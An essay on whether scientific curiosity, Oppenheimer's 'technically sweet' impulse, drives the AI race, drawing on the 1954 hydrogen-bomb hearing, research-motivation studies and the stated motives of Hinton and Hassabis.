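# Scientific Curiosity and the "Technically Sweet" Problem as Drivers of AI Development

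## What it would mean for curiosity to drive AI competition

In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a government security board that when scientists see something "technically sweet," they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. The phrase now refers to a technical solution so elegant and workable that people who see it want to build it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others have applied the remark to artificial intelligence to explain why people keep building systems they think are dangerous.

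The writer Jasmine Sun has held long off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast conversation with Sun, these researchers acknowledge the risks and keep building. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) includes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's job is to reduce that risk, but Anthropic also trains frontier models.

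The same companies are in an AI race, a competition in which developers move faster than they would choose to if the others slowed down. Money, reputation and the fear of losing might be enough to explain that race, even if no one took pleasure in discovery. Whether that pleasure independently sustains the race depends on what counts as curiosity and what "independently" means.

### Puzzle, ribbon and gold

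Psychologists call a motive intrinsic when a person does something for the interest or pleasure of doing it, and extrinsic when the person does it for what it brings, such as pay, promotion or fame. The distinction is central to self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. An extrinsic motive can still be internal. *Intrinsic Motivation*, an overview on the theory's website, gives the example of pride in a finished task, which arises inside a person but is a consequence separable from the task. The overview adds that people in most settings act from several motives at once. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each motive contributes to AI researchers' work than to sort the researchers into the curious and the greedy.

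*What motivates academic scientists to engage in research commercialization* (Lam, 2010) draws on interviews with 36 academics and a survey of about 735 at five British research universities to explain why some patent inventions or found companies. Lam sorted their reasons under three names borrowed from the economists Paula Stephan and Sharon Levin: "puzzle" for the satisfaction of solving problems, "ribbon" for peer recognition and the career that follows from it, and "gold" for money.

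The puzzle, the ribbon and the gold are all easy to find in AI. On the puzzle, Hinton told Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that researchers have "little goals", such as making a computer recognise things in images or generate convincing videos, and do not start from the future of humanity. *Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) applies Lam's terms to people who research AI for games, for whom the ribbon may be a best-paper award, an invitation to speak at an industry event, or a games company's decision to use their method. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) gives an example of gold. At a party, Nielsen met a senior person at a well-known AI startup who thought humanity had about a 50% chance of extinction from AI. When Nielsen asked why, then, they worked there, they answered that in the meantime they got to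 have "a nice house and car".

The categories overlap. Salaries and grants tend to follow recognition, so ribbon often leads to gold. Lam classed research funding as ribbon because the scientists mostly wanted it for work that would earn them standing among their peers. Computing power in AI could be similarly hard to classify. A researcher who leaves a university for a company may seem to be motivated by gold, but may have gone for the company's chips, which make it possible to work on harder puzzles.

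### Motives that resemble curiosity

The wish to be first is the motive people most often confuse with curiosity. Scientists call credit for making a discovery first "priority", and Lam, following the sociologist Robert Merton, describes it as the traditional goal of academic science. Cook draws on the economist Partha Dasgupta's idea that this arrangement produces knowledge cheaply, since prestige costs little to hand out. Priority is a ribbon motive. One way to separate it from curiosity is to imagine that a competitor publishes the answer tomorrow. A researcher who wanted to understand the problem has lost very little and may be delighted, while one who wanted priority has lost it. The test is imperfect, because a published answer also spoils the fun for someone who enjoys solving more than knowing. Still, curiosity alone gives nobody a reason to race, because two people can enjoy understanding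 the same result even though only one of them can have been first.

Some people build AI because they believe that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities) will do great good. In its 2015 founding statement, which the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes, OpenAI wrote that it was hard "to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society". Someone working for that benefit should choose a tedious method over an elegant one if it would cure more diseases, but someone in love with the elegant method might not.

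Lam groups the wish to apply knowledge with intellectual curiosity under "puzzle", following the sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg in treating acting on a principle as a kind of intrinsic motivation. That category is too broad for judging Oppenheimer's remark, which was about the attraction of the solution itself. Lam's figures also suggest that the two motives should be separated. Among scientists with links to industry, a stronger wish to apply knowledge was associated with patenting and founding companies rather than only collaborating with firms, while curiosity had no significant association with that difference.

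Another motive is rivalry, or going ahead because a competing company or country might otherwise get there first. It can motivate people who take no pleasure in the work. In September 2026 Axios described laboratories as begging for someone to slow the race. People who keep going because they fear a competitor have a very good reason to want someone outside to slow the pace, while people who build AI purely for enjoyment have no obvious reason to want this. Such appeals may be partly for show, and a researcher can enjoy the work while dreading its pace, but curiosity alone does not easily explain them.

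### Three meanings of "independently"

In the strictest sense, curiosity drives AI independently if the work would continue without money, status or rivalry. This is believable for some research. A few of the game-AI researchers who answered Cook's questionnaire were studying games they had played for decades, and some had published work only because they were proud of it and wanted to see what people thought. It is less believable for frontier models, because training one takes more chips and electricity than any group of enthusiasts can pay for. AI research could therefore survive the loss of every outside reward even if progress at the frontier slowed sharply or stopped.

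A more modest claim is that curiosity speeds up progress when the other motives are unchanged. Curious researchers may work longer hours, or persist with an odd idea that a bored colleague would drop. This claim can be true when the stronger one is false, and vice versa. Suppose, as a toy model, that the pace of progress equals curiosity multiplied by money. More curiosity then means faster progress as long as there is some money, but without money there is no progress. If high pay instead already draws out everyone's full effort, curiosity adds nothing to the pace, though it might keep the same people working, more slowly, if the pay stopped.

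Adding up the motives is harder if they interfere with each other. Psychologists and economists use the term "crowding out" when an external reward reduces intrinsic motivation. Where this happens, a laboratory that raises salaries gains effort motivated by pay but loses some motivated by curiosity. Lam cites the economist Bruno Frey for this effect, but also cites work by Teresa Amabile and colleagues that suggests highly autonomous people, including some artists and scientists, can be strongly motivated by both their interest in the work and the rewards for it. If frontier researchers are like this, higher pay may add to their motivation without reducing their curiosity.

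Curiosity might also influence who enters the field and what they work on, regardless of its effect on overall speed. Researchers could drift towards the problems they find most interesting. If they found making a model more capable more interesting than checking whether it is safe, capabilities would advance faster than safety work, even if the number of researchers, their effort and their budgets stayed the same.

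Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. When a researcher accepts lower pay for more interesting work, that is some evidence that curiosity influences where people work. It does not show that they produce more once they are there, and because they still draw a salary, it is little evidence of what they would do without one.

### Why individual motives may not set the pace

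Curiosity could be the strongest motive of nearly every researcher in a company and still have little effect on how fast the company moves, because its pace depends on how much capital it raises, how many chips it buys and when its managers decide to release a product. Hinton made the same distinction in the interview with Rogelberg, saying that short-term profits drive the research for the companies' owners, while the researchers want to solve problems they are curious about. If researchers are about as curious this year as they were five years ago, their curiosity also cannot explain why the companies now spend and release products faster, though it may explain why there are people to hire.

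Cook's study suggests that a motive can be common among researchers without appearing in their papers. Cook read every AI-related paper from a 2021 conference on games and noted how each justified the work. The justifications were savings for developers, better business models and new technical capabilities, and no paper mentioned personal interest. Yet when Cook asked authors in an open question why they had written a recent paper, around half named their interest in the topic. Only 27 people replied, and Cook advises readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal. The gap is still plausible, because funders and reviewers ask for reasons that matter to them, and these seldom include a researcher's enjoyment.

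Seniority does not remove the gap between what a scientist wants and what a company does. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to coordinate an AI slowdown. Few people have more say over what a frontier laboratory researches. If the chief scientist's wishes were enough to set the pace, OpenAI would hardly need to coordinate with other companies.

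Curiosity can still matter to companies. A laboratory may depend on a few hundred people with rare skills, and if they would leave for a competitor with more exciting work, managers have a reason to keep the work exciting. Curiosity would then affect the pace of development, but its effect would depend on competition.

### Four views of the technically sweet

Writers on the subject take roughly four positions, and several of them lean on more than one.

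Some hold that curiosity is a driver in its own right, and that able people who see an elegant way to build something will build it whatever the arguments against. The blog post *the Oppenheimer Principle revisited* (2023) makes one of the strongest versions of this claim, stating that in AI the principle "trumps all". But it also tells readers to "follow the money" when discussing how companies treat deepfakes of different politicians, so even this post does not treat curiosity as the only motive.

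Others think that curiosity drove AI until large companies took over. Hinton's career fits this pattern. He worked on neural networks in academia, then sold a small company to Google in 2013. Cook comes close to this view, describing how firms and governments shape game-AI research and urging researchers to become its main driving force again.

A more suspicious view is that talk of curiosity flatters people driven by money or power. Vice's *The People Building AI with Existential Risk Are Really Not Getting Oppenheimer* argues that AI chief executives gain when the public ranks language models with the atomic bomb as a scientific achievement. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to foreign states, and argues that in AI a few players take the profits and leave the public with the risks.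 An essay in *Noema*, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". These critics have good reason to distrust self-reports. Lam found that many scientists did not like to talk about money as a motive, so researchers' accounts of themselves probably overstate curiosity and understate money.

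The last position is that what looks like curiosity is a response to learning that a thing can be built, and therefore that rivals can build it. Events within a few months in the history of the hydrogen bomb support both this view and the first. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that after a workable design appeared in 1951, it attracted some physicists "for purely technical reasons". Hans Bethe had opposed the weapon but had said he would work on it if the Soviet Union might get it first. Once the design made the bomb feasible, he believed that race had begun and joined the work. Oppenheimer saw the connection too, telling the board that the Soviet Union would have a far greater incentive to build the bomb once the Americans had succeeded (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

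In 1951, a physicist who loved the hydrogen bomb's design and one who feared the Soviet Union would have looked much alike to an outsider, since both started work when the calculations came out right. They would have behaved differently only if the Soviets had dropped out, because Bethe, who was motivated by fear, would then have had no reason to stay.

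## What Oppenheimer said about the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer called a weapon "sweet" twice during the 1954 hearing while explaining his views on the hydrogen bomb. The bomb gets its energy from fusing hydrogen, and American physicists expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bombs of the day. On 13 April he told the board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". On 16 April he said that the hydrogen bomb programme of 1951 was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

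Oppenheimer made the first statement while explaining why a committee he chaired had advised the government against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but people often quote it as a remark about the atomic bomb. Word and Silence's blog post *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) places it among memories of Los Alamos and the bombing of Japan. The mistake is easy to make because Oppenheimer went on to draw a comparison, saying "That is the way it was with the atomic bomb" and that he did not think anybody had opposed making it. His claim about opposition was too sweeping, since Joseph Rotblat left the project before the first test and a few other scientists refused to join.

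The hydrogen bomb is also a better test than the atomic bomb of how much a beautiful design can influence people. Many scientists at Los Alamos had a strong reason to build the atomic bomb, however appealing its design, because they feared that Hitler might get one first. Oppenheimer had set out strong reasons in writing against building the hydrogen bomb, but he supported it once a better design appeared.

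### The advice of October 1949

News of the first Soviet atomic explosion, in September 1949, set off a campaign in Washington for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". On 21 October, Oppenheimer wrote about the campaign to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the committee, in a letter that Polenberg reprints. Oppenheimer was "not sure the miserable thing will work", and doubted that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart". He worried more that Congress and the military had come to see the bomb as the answer to Soviet power. Yet he told Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, because they had always known that somebody had to do it.

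Nine days later the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, submitted its report. One member was in Europe, and the eight who attended all opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building it and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the country to invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to build one.

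The members objected to the bomb mainly because of what it would do. Its power had no natural upper limit, so using it would mean deciding to kill vast numbers of civilians, and the majority warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. In the same report, the members asked the government to produce more bomb material and atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, so their objection was not pacifist. The majority thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

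They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but they thought only a full test could settle whether a particular model would work. Calculations could help, but a scientist who was merely curious about whether the Super would work had no harmless way to find out, because someone would have to build one and set it off.

### From a poor design to a good one

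President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, testified that there was then no clear technical programme to follow. New calculations then undermined what optimism there had been in 1949. According to Bethe, more staff would not have sped up the work that year, because nobody knew what they should work on.

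In the spring of 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach. Bethe called it the kind of stroke of genius nobody can plan for. Oppenheimer testified that the new ideas were more inventions than discoveries, and that he could not explain why none of the others had thought of them earlier. *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes this testimony from the uncensored transcript.

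Gordon Dean, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, brought the leading weapons scientists together at Princeton that June, with Oppenheimer presiding. For two days they drew on the board and calculated. Dean recalled that everyone left enthusiastic, and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled" to have something that looked as if it might work. Within four days Dean had committed the commission to a new plant it had no money for in its budget. He said the bickering stopped, and in November 1952 the United States exploded the device.

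### "Tortured" and "sweet"

Gordon Gray, the chairman of the security board, asked when Oppenheimer's moral scruples had developed, and suggested that they had grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer replied that the opposite was true of his scruples about developing it. Once he saw how to do it, he said, it was clear that "one had to at least make the thing", and the only remaining problem was what to do with the bombs. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, and said it was "therefore" possible to argue that the country did not want the bomb even if it could have it.

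The "therefore" is weak as logic, though more convincing as an account of how people argue. If a hydrogen bomb is a weapon of genocide, a neater design does not make it less of one, and may make matters worse by making the bomb easier to produce. But while the design was poor, an official indifferent to the moral case could still oppose the project as a waste of plutonium, so the moral objectors had allies, whom they lost when the design improved. People may also find it easier to renounce a weapon they doubt they can build. In 1950, Bethe had hoped for something similar between governments, thinking that the Americans and the Soviets might more easily give up a weapon that did not yet exist.

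Oppenheimer's second statement is also narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. He most likely meant that people could no longer argue about the programme's technical merit, since he added at once that "the military, the political and the humane problem" remained. He had accepted that the country must make the bomb, and his moral objections now concerned what to do with it. He did not tell Gray that the new design had answered those objections.

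A few minutes earlier, Oppenheimer had told Gray that his moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb formed when he realised "that we would tend to use any weapon we had". Gray asked whether he distinguished sharply between developing a weapon and committing to use it. Oppenheimer said he thought the distinction was sharp, but that the country had not in fact made it. If he was right, scientists who wait until a weapon works to argue about what to do with it will have much less influence by then.

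### Delight in the design

The most familiar interpretation is that Oppenheimer stopped resisting because the new design gave him so much pleasure. Dean's memory of the Princeton meeting supports this. The first statement does too, because Oppenheimer speaks generally about what "you" do when you see something sweet and does not mention orders, money or the Soviet Union.

The best support comes from what Oppenheimer said shortly before that statement. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's transcript for 13 April, the second day of the hearing, he told the board that the committee's advice in the 1949 report had not been based on doubts about feasibility. The objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". Teller and Ulam's work did nothing to address that objection. If Oppenheimer opposed the weapon in 1949 because of what it would do to people, and it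 would do the same in 1951, something else must have changed his mind, and delight in the design is an obvious candidate.

"Sweet" can also describe a design that is reliable and uses few resources. Dean told the board that a programme along the lines of 1949 might have used up the equivalent of 20 to 80 plutonium bombs and then failed after two or three years. Oppenheimer wanted those smaller bombs, and Wellerstein points out that he favoured making hundreds of them for use on the battlefield. A planner who took no pleasure in physics could have opposed the hydrogen bomb when it meant giving up so many smaller bombs and accepted it when it meant giving up fewer. But Oppenheimer told the board that poor economy was not the main or only reason for the 1949 advice, so the saving in bombs probably explains only part of his change of mind.

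Pride in his own contribution may also have been part of why the design thrilled Oppenheimer. He named Teller as the principal inventor, but added that one of his own ideas, "not very ingenious" but very useful, was probably in all of the new weapons.

### News that the bomb could be built

The beauty of the design hardly matters in the explanation Bethe gave in his testimony. In October 1949 Teller invited him to work on the hydrogen bomb full time. Bethe was impressed by Teller's technical ideas but torn about what to do. He refused after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, in which they agreed that even if their side won a war fought with such bombs, it would lose the things it was fighting for.

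Bethe began to work on the bomb after all, part-time at first, when the Korean War broke out in June 1950. No one had a workable design until months later, so the design's elegance cannot have drawn him in. He told the board that his main motive was the hope of showing that the bomb could not be built. The "greatest security for the United States", he said, would have been conclusive proof that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, by which he meant an argument from the laws of nature that every method the physicists could think of would fail. Gray asked if he had hoped that it would be impossible for the Soviet Union too. "Precisely," said Bethe. During the bad months of 1950 he often hoped that the Soviets were wasting their efforts on the problem.

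By the same reasoning, a successful design was alarming, because if physics allowed the United States to build a hydrogen bomb, it allowed the Soviet Union to build one too. Bethe concluded that if hydrogen bombs were possible, the United States should have them first. He would have concluded the same from an ugly design that worked. He spent eight months of 1952 at Los Alamos, and in 1954 he still thought he might have done the wrong thing. Asked whether he would have felt differently in 1949 if Teller's idea had been available then, he said he might have.

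This explanation fits Oppenheimer less well. In 1949 he had expected an American success to spur the Soviets on, because he regarded their atomic programme as largely imitative. Someone who believes that has reason to keep quiet about a good design, since the Soviets would learn nothing from a blackboard in Princeton but would learn from a test. The committee's majority had made this point in 1949, writing that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon".

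The feasibility of a design is a reason to build it only for someone who expects a rival to find it anyway. Oppenheimer came to expect this. In 1954 he told the board that the United States had probably never been able to stop the Soviets, but he said this was clearer to him "now", after the Soviet Union had exploded a weapon that used some fusion. His later belief is therefore poor evidence of what moved him in June 1951. The belief was still reasonable. Wellerstein writes that Soviet scientists had worked out the essentials of the Teller-Ulam approach by the spring of 1954 and tested a bomb in 1955, though historians still disagree about the exact chronology and how much of the work was their own.

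Between 1949 and 1951, the quality of the hydrogen bomb design changed much more than the odds of success. If "better than even" in the 1949 report meant a 60% chance, someone who worried only about whether the bomb was possible should already have been more than half as worried in 1949 as in 1951, when success looked nearly certain. By Bethe's account, the jump in 1951 was larger, because confidence had sunk during 1950, but Oppenheimer compared 1951 with 1949.

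### A defence against the charge of obstruction

Oppenheimer made the remarks while defending himself at a hearing on his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission had suspended the clearance in December 1953 and formally revoked it after the hearing, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. Wellerstein describes the proceedings as a prosecution without the protections of a criminal trial. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed them to the other side. Shortly before the second "sweet" remark, Gray told Oppenheimer that people had accused him of frustrating the development of the hydrogen bomb, and that some had implied his reasons had nothing to do with its feasibility or cost.

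Oppenheimer had good reason to attribute his change of mind to the technology. If the programme made no sense in 1949 but excellent sense in 1951, then his opposition and his later support were both sound advice, and disloyalty wasn't needed to explain the change. Wellerstein reads the testimony as this kind of argument, and thinks Oppenheimer was more "self-serving" than his reputation as a martyr for peace suggests. Dean and Bethe, the two witnesses who confirmed his enthusiasm at Princeton, both testified on his behalf. Dean's account is more credible because he had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the bomb in 1949, but the description "almost thrilled" also supported the case the defence needed to make to the board.

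However, Oppenheimer volunteered that the committee had simply disliked the weapon, which would not have helped him if he wanted his opposition to look technical. He may have risked little by saying so, because Roger Robb, the lawyer who led the questioning against him, had just pointed out that the board had read the whole 1949 report, and Oppenheimer could hardly have hidden its moral language.

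The letter to Conant is more useful here because Oppenheimer wrote it when he was not on trial. In it he was already complaining that the Super might not work and saying that someone had to explore it, so he did not invent his concern with the state of the technology for the board in 1954. The letter also makes his later support look like less of a reversal than the report he signed nine days afterwards suggests.

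Oppenheimer's need to defend himself explains why he stressed the difference between the two designs. It explains much less well his first statement, which described a general habit among scientists of building first and arguing later. He could have defended himself just by saying that the facts had changed. Because his description of the habit was unflattering to scientists and did not help him, it is the part of his testimony that deserves the most trust.

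### Dyson and the "glitter"

The physicist Freeman Dyson described a related temptation in Jon Else's film *The Day After Trinity* (1981). According to the quotation collection WIST, he said that he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself and that it was irresistible to anyone who came to them as a scientist. The attraction he described was the power to make the energy that fuels the stars do one's bidding and to lift a million tons of rock into the sky. He called the result "technical arrogance" and held it partly responsible for all our troubles.

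Oppenheimer's "sweet" described a technical solution, while Dyson's "glitter" described a weapon's effect. A crude, tedious method of making an enormous explosion would have glitter but no sweetness. An elegant proof that such a bomb could never work might please a theorist, but it would give nobody any power. Bethe looked for an argument that the bomb could not work, and finding one could have satisfied his curiosity and ended the project.

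Dyson spent the war as a civilian scientist with the Royal Air Force and met the Los Alamos physicists afterwards, so he could not report their feelings at first hand. But he had enjoyed nuclear engineering himself in the 1950s, when he helped design a reactor and then a spaceship. In 2006 he told Nunan, in *Tim Nunan and Freeman Dyson*, that it was a joyful time, something like a camping trip or a team sport, in which "it didn't matter who got the credit". If he remembered correctly, his motive was intrinsic and he cared little about being credited as first, although he seems to have enjoyed the company as much as the problems.

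Teller worked with Dyson on the reactor. Dyson said that a reactor or a bomb was "all good fun" to Teller, who also believed he was doing something good in both cases. Dyson thought that having fun with a bomb should have been morally different from having fun with a reactor, but that for the people at Los Alamos it had not been. Oppenheimer's remark depends on a similar idea, that people who enjoy the work equally whatever its purpose can't tell from their enjoyment when it is dangerous.

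Yet Dyson (1982), in *Bombs and Poetry*, traced Oppenheimer's part in the atomic bomb to a belief in discipline, a romantic idea of war and a willingness to obey the army, and hardly mentioned pleasure. His evidence was Oppenheimer's letters. In February 1943 Oppenheimer wrote to Rabi that he would take a different stand if he thought the project was the culmination of three centuries of physics, but that to him it was mainly the wartime development of a weapon. In 1944 a naval officer at Los Alamos, Captain Parsons, complained that some of the civilians cared more about experiments than about weapons. Oppenheimer agreed, and assured the army that the laboratory would keep to its orders to produce weapons.

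These letters are hard to reconcile with his 1954 claim that technical sweetness had driven the work on the atomic bomb. He may have been presenting himself to a general in 1944 as he later presented himself to a security board, and Parsons would not have complained unless some of the scientists were absorbed in the physics. But Bethe's testimony agrees with the letters. He told the board that the scientists had a very hard job to do and wanted to get it done, and that he gave little thought to the moral questions until about the time the bomb fell on Japan. The scientists at Los Alamos did build first and argue afterwards, as Oppenheimer said, but the war is enough to explain why.

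### The limits of Oppenheimer's memory

Oppenheimer's memory was failing him on the day of his second statement. He had testified that he did not give Conant his views before the October 1949 meeting, but conceded the error when Robb produced the letter about the ox cart. He had also forgotten a letter about the hydrogen bomb from Glenn Seaborg, the member who missed the meeting. He protested that it was extremely hard to answer questions about things he could not recall saying. Given these lapses, he may have misremembered which of several feelings moved him in 1951. On 13 April he himself said one could only speculate about what the committee would have advised if it had known then what it learned later.

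Oppenheimer is more reliable on the simpler point that, by his own account, he stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb's construction when he saw a good way to build it. He knew the case against the bomb as well as anyone alive. One honest report like this is enough to show that this can happen to a thoughtful person, but not how often it does. When Oppenheimer says "when you see something," he is guessing about other people.

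The programme began before the sweet design existed. Truman had ordered the work more than a year earlier, when the design was still tortured, and his reasons did not depend on whether physicists found it attractive. In 1951 the scientists had a good idea and wanted to work on it. Dean saw the pace pick up at once, but the idea would have sped up the work even if no one at Princeton had found it interesting.

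## What AI's builders say about their motives

In 2015 Hinton, by then working for Google, gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting on machine intelligence in London. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* article (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes his conversation that day with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had warned that AI might cause human extinction. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could offer "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

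Khatchadourian makes the comparison with Oppenheimer in the article. Hinton does not name Oppenheimer in the exchange, though he may have had him in mind. In May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on technology that might be dangerous. The two men were describing slightly different pleasures. Oppenheimer was talking about a design he could already see would work, while Hinton meant the prospect of finding something out, which can keep a person working on a problem for decades even when nothing works.

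Curiosity seems to have outweighed career rewards for Geoffrey Hinton. He took up neural networks, which are networks of simple connected units that learn from examples, as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. Few researchers believed in them, and his supervisor urged him to switch to the dominant approach for the sake of his career. For long stretches of the next forty years, he could probably have won more honors and earned more money by working on something else.

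The danger Hinton weighed against this pleasure in 2015 was more remote than the quotation alone suggests. He expected AI "no sooner than 2070", when he would have been over 120. The political misuse he feared was closer, since he thought agencies such as the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. But he also placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless", apparently referring to Bostrom's complaint earlier that day about people who see no point in trying because they think the problem is hopeless. Someone who believes his choices won't change the outcome has little reason to forgo the pleasure. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that curiosity can outweigh a danger the researcher thinks he could prevent.

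### Hinton's later accounts

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work. The paper added that he no longer used the Oppenheimer line. He seems to have dropped it even though he thought it was accurate. *The Infinity Man*, The Chip Letter's review of Sebastian Mallaby's recent book on the AI company DeepMind, quotes what he later told Mallaby about his answer to Bostrom: "It was very apt. That's why I wish I hadn't used it."

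In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton offered what he called "the normal excuse", that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reports this alongside the $44 million that Google paid for Hinton's company in 2013. The excuse is a reason to feel less guilty, but it doesn't explain why he did the work. A researcher who cared only about the money could use it too. If somebody else would have done the work because other people were just as curious, then curiosity may have driven the field even though no single person's curiosity mattered much.

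In December 2025, Hinton excused his part in developing AI by saying that it might have arrived "a week or two" later without him, whereas science would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein (TMTPost, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, 2025). That estimate is hard to take literally from someone who stuck with an unpopular method for decades. If it is even roughly right, though, his love of discovery barely changed the pace of AI.

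In the same conversation he distinguished between guilty regret, which people feel about something they knew was wrong when they did it, and the regret that comes with hindsight. He said he had only the second kind. While helping to develop AI, he had thought it would be mainly good, and he "wasn't very aware of the risks".

This does not fit well with what he told Bostrom. In 2015 he predicted that governments would use AI to terrorise people, and when Khatchadourian asked him whether humans could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He then stayed at Google for almost eight more years. In 2025 he may have been thinking of the 1970s and 1980s, or he may have meant that he had known of the risks without feeling how serious they were. But the 2015 account deserves more trust, because he gave it while he was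 still doing the research and because it makes him look worse. It describes a man who foresaw abuse and enjoyed the work too much to stop, while the 2025 account describes an optimist who lacked information.

The same rule applies to Hinton's accounts of leaving Google. In a 2023 WNYC Studios broadcast, the presenter began a sentence about what he had left specifically to do, and a recording of Hinton finished it with "blow the whistle". He later told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75, had reached that age, and timed his departure so that he could speak freely. The later account is easier to believe because it is less heroic. It also means that he gave up less by resigning than the headlines implied, so his resignation is weaker evidence of how strongly he felt.

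Hinton has said fairly consistently that he wanted to understand the brain. He told Zhao that a school friend had suggested the brain might spread each memory over many cells, and that his mission ever since had been to understand how the brain learns. He said he had "sort of failed", and that AI came out of the attempt as a side effect. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview with the AI company Sana Labs, he recalled studying physiology at Cambridge to learn how the brain works. The course taught him only how neurons conduct signals, and he was so disappointed that he switched to philosophy.

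Recognition mattered to him as well. In 2025 he told CBS News that he had dreamt of winning a Nobel prize for figuring out how the brain works, and that he had won one without figuring it out. A year later, someone asked him on stage how he compared with Oppenheimer, and he answered that Oppenheimer never got the Nobel Prize in physics. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this answer as a joke. In Lam's terms, his dream combined puzzle and ribbon, but the prize he dreamt of was for solving the puzzle he cared about.

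Hinton has said that money also motivated him. In 2025 he told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that he had gone to Google because he wanted several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties, and could not earn that as an academic. Money therefore helps to explain where he worked after 2013, but not the forty years of work before that.

Hinton's behaviour in retirement is the best evidence that he enjoys research for its own sake. In December 2025 he told Zhao that he was a bit old for further research and that his mission was now to warn people. By October 2026 he was doing research again. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, reports that he discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes instead of the week or so it would once have taken. In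 the same interview he warned that governments might have only a year or two left to prepare for more capable AI.

Hinton no longer has an employer and has little need for another prize, so his experiment comes close to research done for curiosity alone. But he could do it in minutes only because a company had spent a great deal of money on the model he used.

### The cheque Hassabis did not cash

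Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which grew out of the company he co-founded in London in 2010. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Mallaby's book about him, *The Infinity Machine*, opens with the exchange between Hinton and Bostrom. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours and interviewed about a hundred other people.

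Mallaby told a story about Hassabis at a launch event held by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the American think tank where Mallaby is a fellow. As a teenager, Hassabis wrote the software for *Theme Park*, a computer game that sold more than five million copies. His boss offered him a cheque for more than a million dollars in today's money to skip university. Hassabis did not cash it and went to Cambridge to study computer science. CFR's page on the book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) says he turned the offer down to feed his "insatiable scientific curiosity".

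He made this choice long before anyone wanted to write his biography, and he gave up a lot of money to make it. His family did not have much, but the game had already earned him quite a lot, and he drove a Porsche at Cambridge, so he was not choosing between science and hardship. A Cambridge degree might also have made him richer in the end. The story shows that he did not simply take the most money on offer, but he could have made the same choice whether he wanted to understand computers or to do something great with them.

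Demis Hassabis's sale of DeepMind suggests that he did not put money first, but it doesn't show whether curiosity or ambition drove him. According to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Facebook offered more than Google. At dinner with Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg was thrilled by AI, but he was also thrilled by augmented reality and 3D printing when Hassabis brought them up. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see how much more important AI was, and in 2014 he sold to Google for £400 million. He also wanted Google's computers, which would have appealed to both a curious scientist and an ambitious one.

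Hassabis seems to spend little of his fortune. The Chip Letter quotes an exchange in which Mallaby asks him about holiday homes, ski chalets and yachts, and he keeps saying no. He works in an attic with no view. The most extravagant thing he admits to owning is a few first editions of papers by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which cost about £5,000. This is good evidence that he isn't motivated by greed, but it does very little to rule out ambition, since people who want to run things or go down in history often live simply.

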